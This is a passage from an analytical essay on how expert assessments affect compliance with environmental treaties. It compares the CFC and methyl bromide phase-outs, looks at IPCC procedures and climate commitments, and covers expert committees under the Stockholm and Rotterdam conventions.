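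Prices, patents and the state of substitutes cannot have changed much in those three weeks, so the panel's report almost certainly explains the timing. It is less clear why the report persuaded the managers. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. But Maxwell and Briscoe found that the company also expected the report to bring faster regulation, and that one vice-president warned colleagues that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not. They think the decision sped up a change that DuPont had begun in 1986. A manager at ICI, the largest British producer, likewise said it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would eventually disappear.

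DuPont's later conduct suggests that its reading of the evidence continued to depend on its business interests. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaigning website that collects industry warnings. In 1991, with its substitutes closer to market, it cited new measurements and urged the EPA to speed up the timetable. It also defended hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that destroy ozone too, though much less of it. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs and warned Congress that the threat of regulation would discourage investment, but Congress restricted them.

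### The expert panels

The ozone panels exist because Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to convene experts at least a year before each periodic review of their controls. Organisers assembled the first panels hastily in late 1988, and the parties endorsed them the following May. The technology panel was the most unusual. Most of its experts came from companies that used the chemicals under review. In 1990 it absorbed a separate economics panel and became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

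The technology panel needed industry experts, who knew which substitutes worked, but companies ordinarily have little reason to lend their best engineers to people who want to regulate them. Parson argues that the panel overcame this problem because governments had already agreed to halve CFC production. Companies that depended on CFCs urgently needed replacements, and specialists from many firms, protected from antitrust law, could together solve problems that were too hard for even the largest firm alone. Participants also learned where the market was heading and gained the respect of their peers.

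The organisers divided the experts into groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses. Each group examined whether a specific technology could replace a specific chemical in a given application. At first the organisers excluded CFC manufacturers' experts because negotiators distrusted those firms after years of obstruction. From 1990 the organisers admitted these experts to the specialist groups, though Gareau notes that producers could not sit on the main panel.

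To limit bias, the organisers chose people whose expertise overlapped but whose commercial interests conflicted. If someone selling a new solvent exaggerated its performance, advocates of other solvents could challenge the claim, as could the electronics manufacturers who would have to use it. According to Parson, the panel repeatedly found that companies could cut ozone-depleting chemicals faster than anyone had believed, and its judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Its members also shared what they had learned with their industries and urged others to follow. Companies stayed consistently ahead of the legal requirements. In terms of the decision condition introduced earlier, the panel reduced the cost that governments expected and, by spreading working solutions, the actual cost.

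The panel's experts were sometimes too pessimistic. The group on halons could not agree on a full phase-out because the available substitutes were imperfect, so it proposed a 60 per cent cut. But production for most uses ended within a few years, before chemical substitutes were fully on the market, because users stopped wasting halons in tests and drew on large existing stocks.

The technology panel also advises on exemptions. A government that still needs a chemical after its phase-out deadline can request an exemption by submitting a nomination, normally in January. UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* explains that the relevant committee checks the request against the parties' agreed criteria and publishes a recommendation. The parties then decide at their annual meeting. For CFCs, a use qualifies as "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical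 for society to function, and no feasible alternative exists.

Governments nominate the panel's members, who serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government or company. They work by consensus, but their reports must reflect minority views. Every year they must disclose relevant jobs, shares, patents, consultancies and funding, and they must report any material change within 30 days. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest. A member who keeps an interest confidential must stay out of all discussions on that topic, and three-quarters of the panel can exclude a colleague from an area of work. These rules took their current form in 2012, so they cannot explain the success of the CFC phase-out. In its first decade the panel relied more on simpler rules and on the rivalry among its members.

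### Rival explanations

Parson gives the most credit to official assessments. Gareau quotes him as writing that claims made directly by researchers had no effect on policy outcomes before the discovery of the ozone hole, because each side chose the results that suited it. Parson also wrote that bargaining determined the terms agreed in Montreal, but he argues that an authoritative assessment changes the bargaining. According to a 2011 summary of *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, his 1993 study of the negotiations, international institutions made it harder for governments to obstruct talks with spurious scientific disagreement. The new panels' findings were then decisive for the stronger controls of the 1990s.

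The technology studies of 1979 and the later panel reached very different conclusions about how far industry could cut CFCs, which supports Parson's view. But the comparison does not isolate the panel's effect, because chemists had made a decade of progress in between. More importantly, companies that still hoped to prevent regulation in 1979 had to prepare for it in 1989. Parson himself regards this change in incentives as crucial.

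Grundmann credits scientists who campaigned for controls, above all Rowland, who spoke to Congress, schools and the press. He rejects the idea that scientists prevailed because they agreed with each other. The United States banned CFC sprays before anyone had data on ozone loss, and the Ozone Trends Panel reported after the treaty. When the ozone hole appeared, the campaigning scientists already had public credibility and could press for action. Lovelock, an early opponent of CFC regulation, told Grundmann that the public and politicians would probably never have taken the issue seriously if Rowland had not been so "missionary about this". His testimony is persuasive because he disapproved of Rowland's methods at the time.

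Advocacy explains the spray-can ban better than it explains the timing of the treaty. Rowland and his allies had made their case since 1974, yet world CFC production began to rise again in the early 1980s. Public pressure does not seem to have been especially strong either. Dialogue Earth cites an American poll, from the winter after the Montreal meeting, in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. The campaigners may have influenced officials and legislators more than the public.

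Gareau argues that the treaty was the best outcome the large CFC producers could have expected. It gave them years to develop substitutes, prevented unilateral American trade restrictions, and favoured companies with the money to innovate. He reports that some of the new chemicals generated returns up to ten times those of CFCs. These advantages explain why DuPont could support a treaty in 1986 while denying any immediate hazard.

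The profits were far from guaranteed, however. Electronics companies cleaned their circuit boards with water-based solutions, or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning, and so did not need the replacement DuPont had planned to sell them. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and arranged to ban the most widely used HCFC. Gareau acknowledges that Parson doubts DuPont accepted the treaty to make more money. Gareau also thinks DuPont would not have changed its position so easily if new discoveries had not persuaded its chief scientists.

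Campaigning by scientists best explains the early American ban, and commercial opportunity helps explain why DuPont backed a treaty in 1986. The assessments best explain what happened from 1988, when governments took on stricter obligations and companies cut CFCs faster than the law required. The Protocol's fund for developing countries, grace periods and trade measures also contributed to compliance in those years.

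Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, call this gradual deepening "start and strengthen" and credit it partly to independent advice that went to governments without political editing. Stephen Andersen helped lead the technology panel, so this is an insider's view, but it fits the sequence of events. Their explanation raises the question of what happens when the experts recommend a cut that an important industry does not want.

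### Methyl bromide

Farmers use the fumigant methyl bromide to sterilise soil, especially before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Its bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine does. In 1992, the year experts published a special assessment of it, the parties agreed to freeze its production and consumption from 1995. Further assessments found that ending its use by 2001 would do more to reduce excess chlorine in the atmosphere than eliminating any other remaining substance, lowering the total by 13 per cent. In 1997 the parties agreed that industrialised countries would phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015.

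The United States was the largest user, with about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, or nearly 40 per cent of the world total. About half of this went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. At first the American government pressed for the earliest phase-out, because its Clean Air Act already required one at home and American growers feared that they would lose the chemical while foreign competitors kept it. France and Israel, which had large producers, opposed international restrictions. The American government later moved its domestic deadline from 2001 to 2005 to match the treaty, and then asked for exemptions beyond that date.

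Experts on the methyl bromide committee, part of the same technology panel, disagreed from the start. The committee had 65 members when it reported in 1994, including representatives of producers that had no plans to sell substitutes. Manufacturers and many users fought to have the committee conclude that no alternatives existed, then attacked its report. In 1995 most members thought the world could halve production by 2001, but some thought it could end production entirely and others thought it could cut only a few per cent. When the committee later raised its estimate of the feasible cut to 75 per cent, producers accused it of yielding to American political pressure. The committee replied that the industry was protecting the status quo instead of developing alternatives.

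Gareau quotes Parson's finding that the committee's leaders met the kind of obstruction they had expected from CFC producers in 1989. The CFC producers had not obstructed the panel once they joined it, but they had substitutes to sell. Parson's theory of assessment predicts this difference, since he argues that companies contribute honestly only if they need the assessment to succeed and do not believe they can block further controls.

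The committee's findings nevertheless became steadily more favourable to a phase-out. In 1998 it reported that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses and that no crop needed methyl bromide. In 2003 it found the alternatives technically and economically viable for strawberries and tomatoes. The American government relied instead on studies in which agricultural economists and scientists at the University of California, Davis, predicted that some growers would lose money and market share to competing regions. The California Strawberry Commission had helped to fund these studies. Another economist calculated that, even under cautious assumptions, the final cost to growers would be a fraction of the figure in the American exemption request.

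The exemption rules favoured the growers. A government requesting a "critical use" exemption for methyl bromide must determine that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and that no feasible alternative suits the crops and circumstances concerned. The use does not have to be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. A global finding that alternatives exist therefore could not rule out an exemption, because a government could respond with a study of a particular crop in a particular place.

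At the parties' meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, other governments refused the American request. An American delegate, Claudia McMurray, warned that rejection would undermine "the Protocol's record of fairness" and could "shatter the fragile coalition" in the United States that supported international agreements. Gareau describes this as a threat to leave the treaty. The words he quotes do not mention withdrawal, but they are clearly a warning. McMurray was also appealing to legitimacy to argue for a weaker obligation.

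The parties eventually allowed American strawberry and tomato growers almost 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, the year its use was supposed to end. This was about two-fifths of what the country had used in 1991. It was also more than the agreed schedule had allowed in 2003, when a 70 per cent cut was meant to bring American use down to about 7,500 tonnes. For 2007 the American exemptions still exceeded 5,000 tonnes, while the European Union's, the next largest, came to 700. The American share of all exemptions rose from almost half in 2005 to more than 90 per cent in 2009, as other countries gave up the chemical faster.

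None of this necessarily violated the Protocol, since the parties had approved the exemptions. A compliance record would show a country meeting its obligations, even though those obligations had become much less demanding.

The exemptions did not last indefinitely. Canan and colleagues, including Gareau, wrote in 2015 that even exceptional cases such as methyl bromide had eventually been resolved. UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) has no volume on critical-use requests, and its chapter on methyl bromide deals with quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which the phase-out has never covered. The high cost to one industry appears to have delayed the phase-out in farming by years without preventing it.

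### How far the comparison goes

CFCs and methyl bromide fell under the same treaty and the same system of expert panels, but their phase-outs went differently. This suggests that a respected panel is not enough to bring about compliance.

| | CFCs | Methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|
| Producers' interest in substitutes | Large producers expected to sell them | Producers had none to sell |
| Experts' advice | Broad agreement that rapid cuts were feasible | Growing evidence of alternatives, but constant dispute |
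| Main test for an exemption | Necessary for health or safety, or critical for society | Loss would cause significant market disruption |
| American position | Led the push for controls from 1986 | Led the push for a phase-out, then for exemptions |
| Result | About 95 per cent of use eliminated | Large exemptions for years after the 2005 deadline |

Gareau concludes that economic advantage made the difference, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The science on methyl bromide was weaker. In 1997 experts lowered their estimate of its power to deplete ozone, measured against a standard CFC, from 0.7 to 0.4. The new figure was still twice the level at which American law required a phase-out, but the revision helped opponents portray the science as unsettled. The exemption rule was also looser, and the American request for a strawberry exemption would have been very hard to defend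 under the CFC test. But costs partly shaped this rule, because the parties introduced an exemption for agriculture in response to opposition from American farming interests.

Trust in the experts differed too, so the comparison cannot show what a fully trusted panel would have achieved when compliance was costly. Gareau writes that both sides used the committee's apparent illegitimacy as a political weapon. The distrust arose largely from the stakes. Producers with no substitutes had a strong reason to attack the committee, whoever sat on it, and excluding them would have given them another complaint. This weakens the case that a defender of the legitimacy theory could argue, that a better-balanced committee would have persuaded the United States.

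Comparing the United States with the European Union avoids some of these problems, because both had the same scientific estimates, the same committee and the same exemption rule. The European Union decided in 1999 to end its consumption of methyl bromide by 2005. It also took exemptions, but had reduced them to 700 tonnes by 2007. The American government defended an industry that was losing sales abroad, and received exemptions for more than seven times as much. Differences in soils, pests and domestic politics may account for part of the gap, but the same expert advice did not make the two equally willing to bear the cost of phasing out the chemical.

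## Why has wide acceptance of the climate panel's findings not brought strong compliance?

In March 2023 governments accepted the IPCC's findings in a UN General Assembly resolution adopted without a vote. The resolution cited the scientific consensus in the IPCC's reports, including that human emissions are "unequivocally the dominant cause" of the warming since the mid-20th century. It also noted a "significant gap" between the emission cuts countries had pledged and those needed to meet their own temperature goals. *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice advisory opinion that the resolution requested, reproduces the full text. Ozone rules grew much stricter once governments agreed on the science and companies had substitutes to sell, but climate rules have not tightened in the same way.

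### How governments and scientists make an IPCC report

The IPCC carries out no research of its own. Its authors are volunteers who assess published studies, and its 195 member governments decide by consensus which reports they will write, according to a statement that the IPCC issued in January 2026. The work usually goes through five stages:

1. The panel's elected scientific leaders convene experts to draft an outline, which governments amend and agree.
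2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The scientific leaders choose among the nominees, looking for a balance of regions as well as expertise.
3. The authors write a first draft for other experts to review, then a second draft for both experts and governments. They have to consider every comment, and the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming drew about 42,000.
4. Governments comment on the final draft of the "summary for policymakers", which condenses a very long report into a few dozen pages.
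5. Government delegates and authors meet, often for a week or more, and go through the summary line by line.

Governments "approve" the summary in this way but only "accept" the long report beneath it. Acceptance means that they consider the report balanced, though they have not debated each sentence. The distinction appears in the meeting reports of Third World Network, an alliance of campaigning groups.

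In the approval session, any government can object to a sentence, and the chair looks for wording that nobody opposes. The authors are also present and can refuse any wording that their chapters do not support. Governments therefore have a large say in what the summary mentions, but the scientists protect its accuracy. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates resisted the finding that people were changing the climate, and the session eventually settled on "a discernible human influence". By 2021 the governments had approved a summary that called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

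Supporters of this procedure think it commits governments to the findings, because a delegate who has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it in treaty talks a few months later, and so will the ministry that sent her. But a government can take part and still refuse the commitment. When the panel approved the 1.5°C report in October 2018, the American delegation declared that accepting the report did not imply endorsing its findings.

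The procedure is also slow. The seventh assessment began in July 2023. Governments agreed the outlines of its three main reports in February 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025), and the panel chose the authors that August. The first report will not appear before the spring of 2028. That pace suits atmospheric physics better than it would suit artificial intelligence, for which some people have proposed a panel modelled on the IPCC.

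Government approval can also make the summary more cautious, especially about responsibility for emissions. In Berlin in 2014, governments approving the summary on mitigation (reducing emissions) removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts remained in the underlying report, where far fewer ministers would see them. Nobody had shown that the figures were wrong, but some governments feared that others would use the groupings against them in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement.

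### India and the choice of experts

Frank Biermann's study of India covered the 1990s, when most of the panel's authors came from rich countries. He linked the weak influence of global assessments in India to the fact that few Indians had helped write them and that they framed the problems in ways that reflected the concerns of the North.

The Indian objections were partly about fairness. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, environmentalists in Delhi, attacked an American institute's ranking that placed India among the world's five largest emitters. They argued that it treated methane from subsistence rice farming as equivalent to carbon dioxide from cars. Indian scientists also disputed the data, since their measurements put methane from the country's rice fields at roughly a tenth of an earlier American estimate. Leaving people out had probably made the estimates less accurate as well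 as the process less fair, as it had with the inshore fishermen of Newfoundland.

The IPCC changed its participation rules during the 1990s. Each chapter must now have at least one author from a developing country, and normally has two or more. Each working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and a central fund pays the travel costs of authors from developing countries. Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, chaired the panel from 2002 to 2015.

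After these reforms, India became more active, and in 2009 it promised to lower its emissions per unit of economic output. But it continued to reject binding limits on its total emissions because it held that rich countries had caused most of the warming and should cut first. This suggests that unfair participation was not the main obstacle to Indian commitments. Biermann's finding explains why Indian officials once paid little attention to the reports better than it explains what they were willing to promise after they began to take part.

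### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries. Canada promised to bring its average emissions in 2008–2012 to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. By 2011 they were about 17 per cent above it, and the government announced that it would withdraw. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that buying enough emission credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and that the treaty did not cover the two largest emitters, China and the United States. He did not base the decision on any fault in the IPCC's science. Canada also had little reason to complain of exclusion, since Canadian scientists had written for the panel from the start.

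Under the Kyoto Protocol's rules, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. Canada avoided this penalty by leaving just before the first period ended.

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on American withdrawals from climate bodies reports that domestic opposition centred on the lack of limits for major developing countries such as China and India, and that President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. All the countries that remained bound by their Kyoto targets to the end met them, some by buying credits. Several former communist countries did so easily, because much of their heavy industry had collapsed before they signed. Downs and colleagues warn about this kind of record, in which high compliance comes from states that had little left to do or had chosen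 to stay.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. This brought in nearly every government, including China's and India's, but left each largely free to decide how demanding its obligation would be. Every year UNEP compares the pledges with what the temperature goals require. Its report of October 2026 concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C, at least temporarily. On the lowest path that would bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, global emissions would have to fall by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035, relative to 2025. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the current pledges, even if fully implemented, would cut emissions by only 5–8 per cent by 2030 and 11–15 per cent by 2035.

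The same UNEP report projects 2.6°C of warming this century if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Failure to carry out the pledges accounts for about 0.2°C. Even if countries kept them, projected warming would exceed the looser Paris limit, "well below" 2°C, by more than 0.6°C. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from emissions cuts that governments have declined to promise, and less of it from promises they are not on course to keep.

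Countries that appear to be complying with their climate pledges provide little evidence that the pledges are working. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, pointed out that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, while those on track have typically chosen targets weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway.

### "Welcome" or "note"

Governments had asked for the 1.5°C report when they adopted the Paris Agreement. It found that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030, and to reach net zero around 2050. Two months after the panel approved the report, negotiators at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, considered a sentence that would "welcome" it. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The other countries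 would not accept the weaker word, and negotiators dropped the text.

In UN documents, to "note" a report is to acknowledge that it exists, while to "welcome" it suggests approval. The American delegation said welcoming the report would amount to endorsing it. Small island states insisted on "welcome" because they wanted to cite the report when they demanded larger cuts. Both sides thus expected the report's status to affect later bargaining over obligations.

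All four objecting countries are major oil and gas producers. They had let the summary through line by line in October and had found no mistake in it since. Saudi Arabia did raise the report's gaps and uncertainties at the next round of talks, in Bonn in June 2019, but the authors had already described these. The sequence suggests that the four countries objected mainly to the policies the report would support, and a more inclusive panel could not have met that objection.

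The conference ended with a compromise in which governments welcomed the "timely completion" of the report but not its content. But at Glasgow in 2021, the parties to the Paris Agreement recognised the report's central comparison, that the effects of warming would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and resolved to pursue efforts towards the lower limit. This decision later became legally important.

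### From findings to legal duties

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave its opinion on what states must do about climate change. It recorded the participants' agreement that the IPCC's reports are the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of the problem. Before the hearings, the judges met past and present IPCC authors. In *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, the lawyer Caroline Foster thinks this meeting probably made the court more confident about the science in its opinion.

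The court used the findings to work out how much care the law requires. Customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty, requires them to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. The duty applies when there is a risk of such harm. The court judges that risk by how probable and how serious the harm is, and here it could rely on IPCC findings, such as the finding that damage grows with every increment of warming. States must take more care when the risk is graver, so the court called the standard "stringent". What a state must do also depends on its capabilities, but scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay.

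The court applied similar reasoning to the Paris Agreement. It held that governments have only limited discretion over their pledges, rejecting the argument of large emitters, including the United States, that the treaty left the content to each government. It treated 1.5°C as the parties' primary goal, relying partly on the Glasgow decision. It held that the pledges must together be capable of meeting that goal and that each government must do its utmost. On this reading, a country that makes a weak pledge and keeps it may still be breaking the law.

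The opinion itself is not binding, but it interprets treaties and customary rules that are. The customary duties also apply to countries outside the Paris Agreement. The court drew the duties from legal rules and used the IPCC's findings to decide what those rules require, so the findings themselves did not become law. The court did not judge individual countries or calculate their shares of the emissions cuts. Foster notes that it also did not examine the possible pathways to 1.5°C, such as those with and without a temporary overshoot or carbon dioxide removal.

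An IPCC report can therefore raise the legal pressure to comply, the term R in the decision condition from the first section, but only because a court connected it to duties that already existed. The effect on emissions will depend on whether national judges and governments use the opinion. UNEP published its figures on the gap 15 months later, too soon for a fair test of that effect.

### The American withdrawal

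On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC, the 1992 UN climate convention and dozens of other international bodies, on the grounds that they "no longer serve American interests". He had ordered an exit from the Paris Agreement a year earlier. The Senate had approved the convention by 92 votes to none, and American lawyers disagree about whether a president can leave such a treaty without the Senate's consent. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after a government gives written notice.

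Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part in the IPCC. The panel is not a treaty and has no exit procedure, so a government that wants to leave can only stop participating. According to Carbon Brief, American officials missed a session for the first time in the panel's history in early 2025, and the government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment. Universities and other organisations nominated American scientists instead, and 55 authors from American institutions are working on the three main reports. Philanthropists are helping to pay for their travel. American funding is harder to replace, because the United States has provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions to the panel since it was founded.

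Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, points out that the United States can no longer shape the summaries for policymakers. The country therefore can't object to the text before it is approved, but a future administration can say that no American official approved it.

The stated reason for leaving was national interest, though disbelief evidently played a part, since Trump had called climate change a "con job" at the UN in September 2025. Besides giving up its own obligations, the United States threatened tariffs and visa restrictions in 2025 against countries that supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and governments then postponed the plan. Such pressure makes an obligation harder to accept, even for countries that accept the science.

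### When to publish the next reports

The remaining members have argued for nearly three years about when to publish the panel's three reports. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second one ends in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports published in time for it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that timeline, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026).

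By the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, both sides could accept publishing the report on physical science in the spring of 2028. They disagreed about when to publish the other two, on the impacts of climate change and on mitigation. One option was July and September 2028, and another, based on submissions by India and Saudi Arabia, was April and July 2029. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports their arguments for waiting. India said it was concerned about the "meaningful participation" of scientists from developing countries, and Saudi Arabia objected to a plan driven by "the political priorities of a select group". India also noted that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, before two of the reports could appear even on most of the faster schedules.

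The dispute involves a trade-off between salience and legitimacy. Reports that arrive after the stocktake will be less useful to negotiators, but a rushed schedule favours governments with large staffs and scientists with good access to journals. The case for delay would be more convincing if the poorest countries, which have the smallest staffs, supported it as a group, but the least developed countries and the small islands have mostly asked for the earlier dates. Saudi Arabia and Russia would also clearly benefit from a stocktake without a new report on how to cut emissions. India's concern has a longer history, as the dispute over methane shows, and deserves to be taken more seriously, though India too has an interest in avoiding pressure for larger cuts.

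The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in a row that failed to settle the dates. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reports that the panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed a timetable by the end of 2026. Governments also disagreed about the budget, because some countries thought that certain spending plans favoured one timetable. At an online session in early December, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026), which is after Skea's deadline.

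Some governments could not join the online session that decided the panel's budget, thirty years after the panel began to reform its rules on authorship. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard for them to take part. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session, a negotiator from Chad said afterwards that fewer than ten had managed to.

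### Flawed assessments or costly cuts?

The IPCC's reports take years, their summaries leave out politically awkward comparisons, and some governments still struggle to take part in the process, but these defects do not appear to be the main cause of weak commitments. If they were, the governments that trusted the panel most should have accepted the deepest obligations. Canada had every reason to trust it, yet withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol when it faced the cost of meeting its target. At the International Court of Justice, large emitters accepted the IPCC's reports as the best available science while arguing that almost nothing limited their freedom to set their own pledges. Better reports would not have changed that argument, because it did not depend on doubting the findings.

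Free riding accounts for these cases more easily. As Resources explains, all countries share the benefits of one country's cuts, so a government gains little by acting unless others act too. Its share of the benefits is the s in the decision condition, and s stays small even when a report is frightening.

But if free riding were the only obstacle, there would have been less action than there has been. Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and solar and wind power have spread faster than even optimistic forecasts. The IPCC may have contributed by keeping governments interested in these technologies, though its effect is hard to separate from that of falling prices. Some of the resistance that looks like free riding is also a domestic dispute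 over who loses money. A coal region will fight a closure whether or not foreign countries are closing their own mines.

Costs also help cause the defects. Governments removed the charts in Berlin and contested the word "welcome" in Katowice because they could see what other countries would ask of them next. If governments no longer approved the summary line by line, it would probably be blunter, but they could also disown it more easily.

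The evidence suggests that commitments are weak mainly because of cost, including the cost of cuts that each country is unwilling to make when others can benefit without paying. Defects in the assessments matter more where officials doubt the facts or had no part in gathering them, as in India in the 1990s. Even a perfect report would leave out how much each country should cut, because the IPCC's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The International Court of Justice ruled that the pledges must add up to the goal, but it did not say how much each country should cut either.

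## What happens when treaties tie obligations to experts' findings?

Some regimes make an expert finding a formal step towards a binding rule, whereas an IPCC report triggers no legal procedure. Trusted findings should be most likely to produce obligations under these regimes, but results have varied widely across persistent chemicals, asbestos, fish quotas and hormone-treated beef.

### Persistent organic pollutants

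The Stockholm Convention of 2001 controls chemicals that break down slowly, build up in animals and people, and travel long distances. Governments began with 12 chemicals, including DDT and PCBs, and agreed on a procedure for adding more. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) reproduces the treaty's text.

Any party can propose a chemical. A review committee of 31 experts, nominated by governments from every region, screens it against set criteria. For example, a chemical with a half-life of more than two months in water counts as persistent. If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile and decides whether long-range transport is likely to cause harm significant enough that "global action is warranted". A lack of full certainty must not stop the proposal. The committee examines control measures, substitutes and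 social costs only after that decision, and then recommends whether to list the chemical. Governments and observers can submit information throughout.

The parties make the final decision. They must take "due account" of the committee's recommendation but need not follow it, and they can revive a proposal that the committee has twice set aside. They normally decide by consensus, but three-quarters of those voting can adopt a listing if consensus fails. A government that objects then has a year to opt out. Some countries, including India, declared when they joined that no new listing would bind them until they ratified it.

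A party can avoid non-compliance by opting out of new obligations. When the European Community was preparing to join the treaty, the European Commission (2003) proposed that it be required to reject any new listing that the Community had not put into law within a year, "to avoid situations of non-compliance".

The committee's recommendations have strongly influenced the parties' decisions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) observes that the convention "prides itself on never overturning a recommendation from its expert body". In 2022, for instance, the parties banned PFHxS, a group of industrial chemicals, and followed the committee's advice to allow no exemptions. The UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) reprints their decision. Ramon Guardans, who reviewed the treaty's screening and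 monitoring in 2024, considers its way of working reliable.

Governments that dislike a recommendation usually ask for exemptions instead of opposing the listing. In 2025 the parties agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, a widely used pesticide, but exempted its use for certain combinations of crop and pest and against locusts, cattle ticks and termites. They also listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which make plastics flexible, but with many exemptions, including one that allows their use in some ammunition paints until 2041. The committee had examined the alternatives and had not thought many of these exemptions necessary. The European Union asked other parties to stop adding exemptions at the last minute, although an observer recalled that the EU had itself requested some for defence.

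A dispute over aircraft showed how much the committee depends on industry for information. The airline industry had assured the committee that manufacturers were already replacing UV-328, a plastic additive, and the parties banned the substance in 2023. It was then found in the tape and adhesives of nearly 4,000 aircraft on order for more than 60 countries, at 8 or 9 grams per plane. Several governments opted out of the listing so that accepting delivery would not put them in breach. In 2025, at Ethiopia's request, the parties reopened a listing for the first time and allowed the additive's use in aircraft until the end of 2030. Many delegates worried that companies would learn to ignore the committee and ask for exemptions later.

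There is less evidence that parties comply with the treaty than that they add chemicals to its list. The parties could not agree on a compliance mechanism until 2023, 19 years after the treaty took effect. They had also committed to stop using PCBs in equipment by 2025, and that spring many expressed serious concern about meeting the treaty's PCB deadlines. Nearly all governments submitted their first national plans, but fewer have updated them as the list has grown.

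### Selin's account of a regional assessment

The Stockholm Convention relied heavily on work done for a much smaller group of countries. In Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998, European and North American governments agreed a protocol on persistent pollutants under their convention on air pollution. The protocol covered 16 substances, including all 12 in the first version of the Stockholm Convention. The two agreements also share several numerical criteria, such as the two-month half-life in water.

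The global treaty's regional origins might have made it seem unfair to countries outside the region. In *From Regional to Global Assessment*, Noelle Selin (2000) examined what negotiators had learned from the regional assessments and how the wider group of countries saw those assessments. She concluded that organisers could avoid problems of credibility and legitimacy by applying the regional work carefully, but that salience was a more lasting risk. The existing studies made it easier to set an agenda and reach consensus, but may have done so by leaving out information that mattered to all the participants.

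DDT illustrates her concern. Northern governments had largely stopped using it and worried about residues that drifted into the Arctic. Many African governments needed to know what else would control the mosquitoes that spread malaria, and how much it would cost. The treaty accommodated them by permitting DDT for disease control, and in 2025 many of these governments still said they could not give it up.

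Biermann's study of India found that the foreign origin of global assessments weakened their influence. In Selin's case, the foreign origin of the pollution studies was less of an obstacle, perhaps because governments outside Europe and North America later had seats on the review committee. The first 12 chemicals were also relatively easy to give up, since most were already being phased out, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

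### Chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer and is the only form of asbestos still in wide commercial use. When a chemical is listed under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, exporters must respect each country's decision on whether to accept imports, and importing governments receive a guidance document on the chemical's dangers, but the chemical is not banned.

The procedure starts when governments report that they have banned or severely restricted a substance. If reports from at least two regions meet the treaty's criteria, the Chemical Review Committee recommends listing. This committee also has 31 members, nominated by governments and spread across the regions. But the final decision requires consensus, with no provision for a vote, so a single party can block it.

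An interim expert committee recommended listing chrysotile and four other forms of asbestos in 2001, according to UN News (2003). Governments accepted the other four but left out chrysotile. The permanent committee recommended chrysotile again in February 2005. In 2006 the parties agreed by consensus that it met the criteria for listing, but they did not list it.

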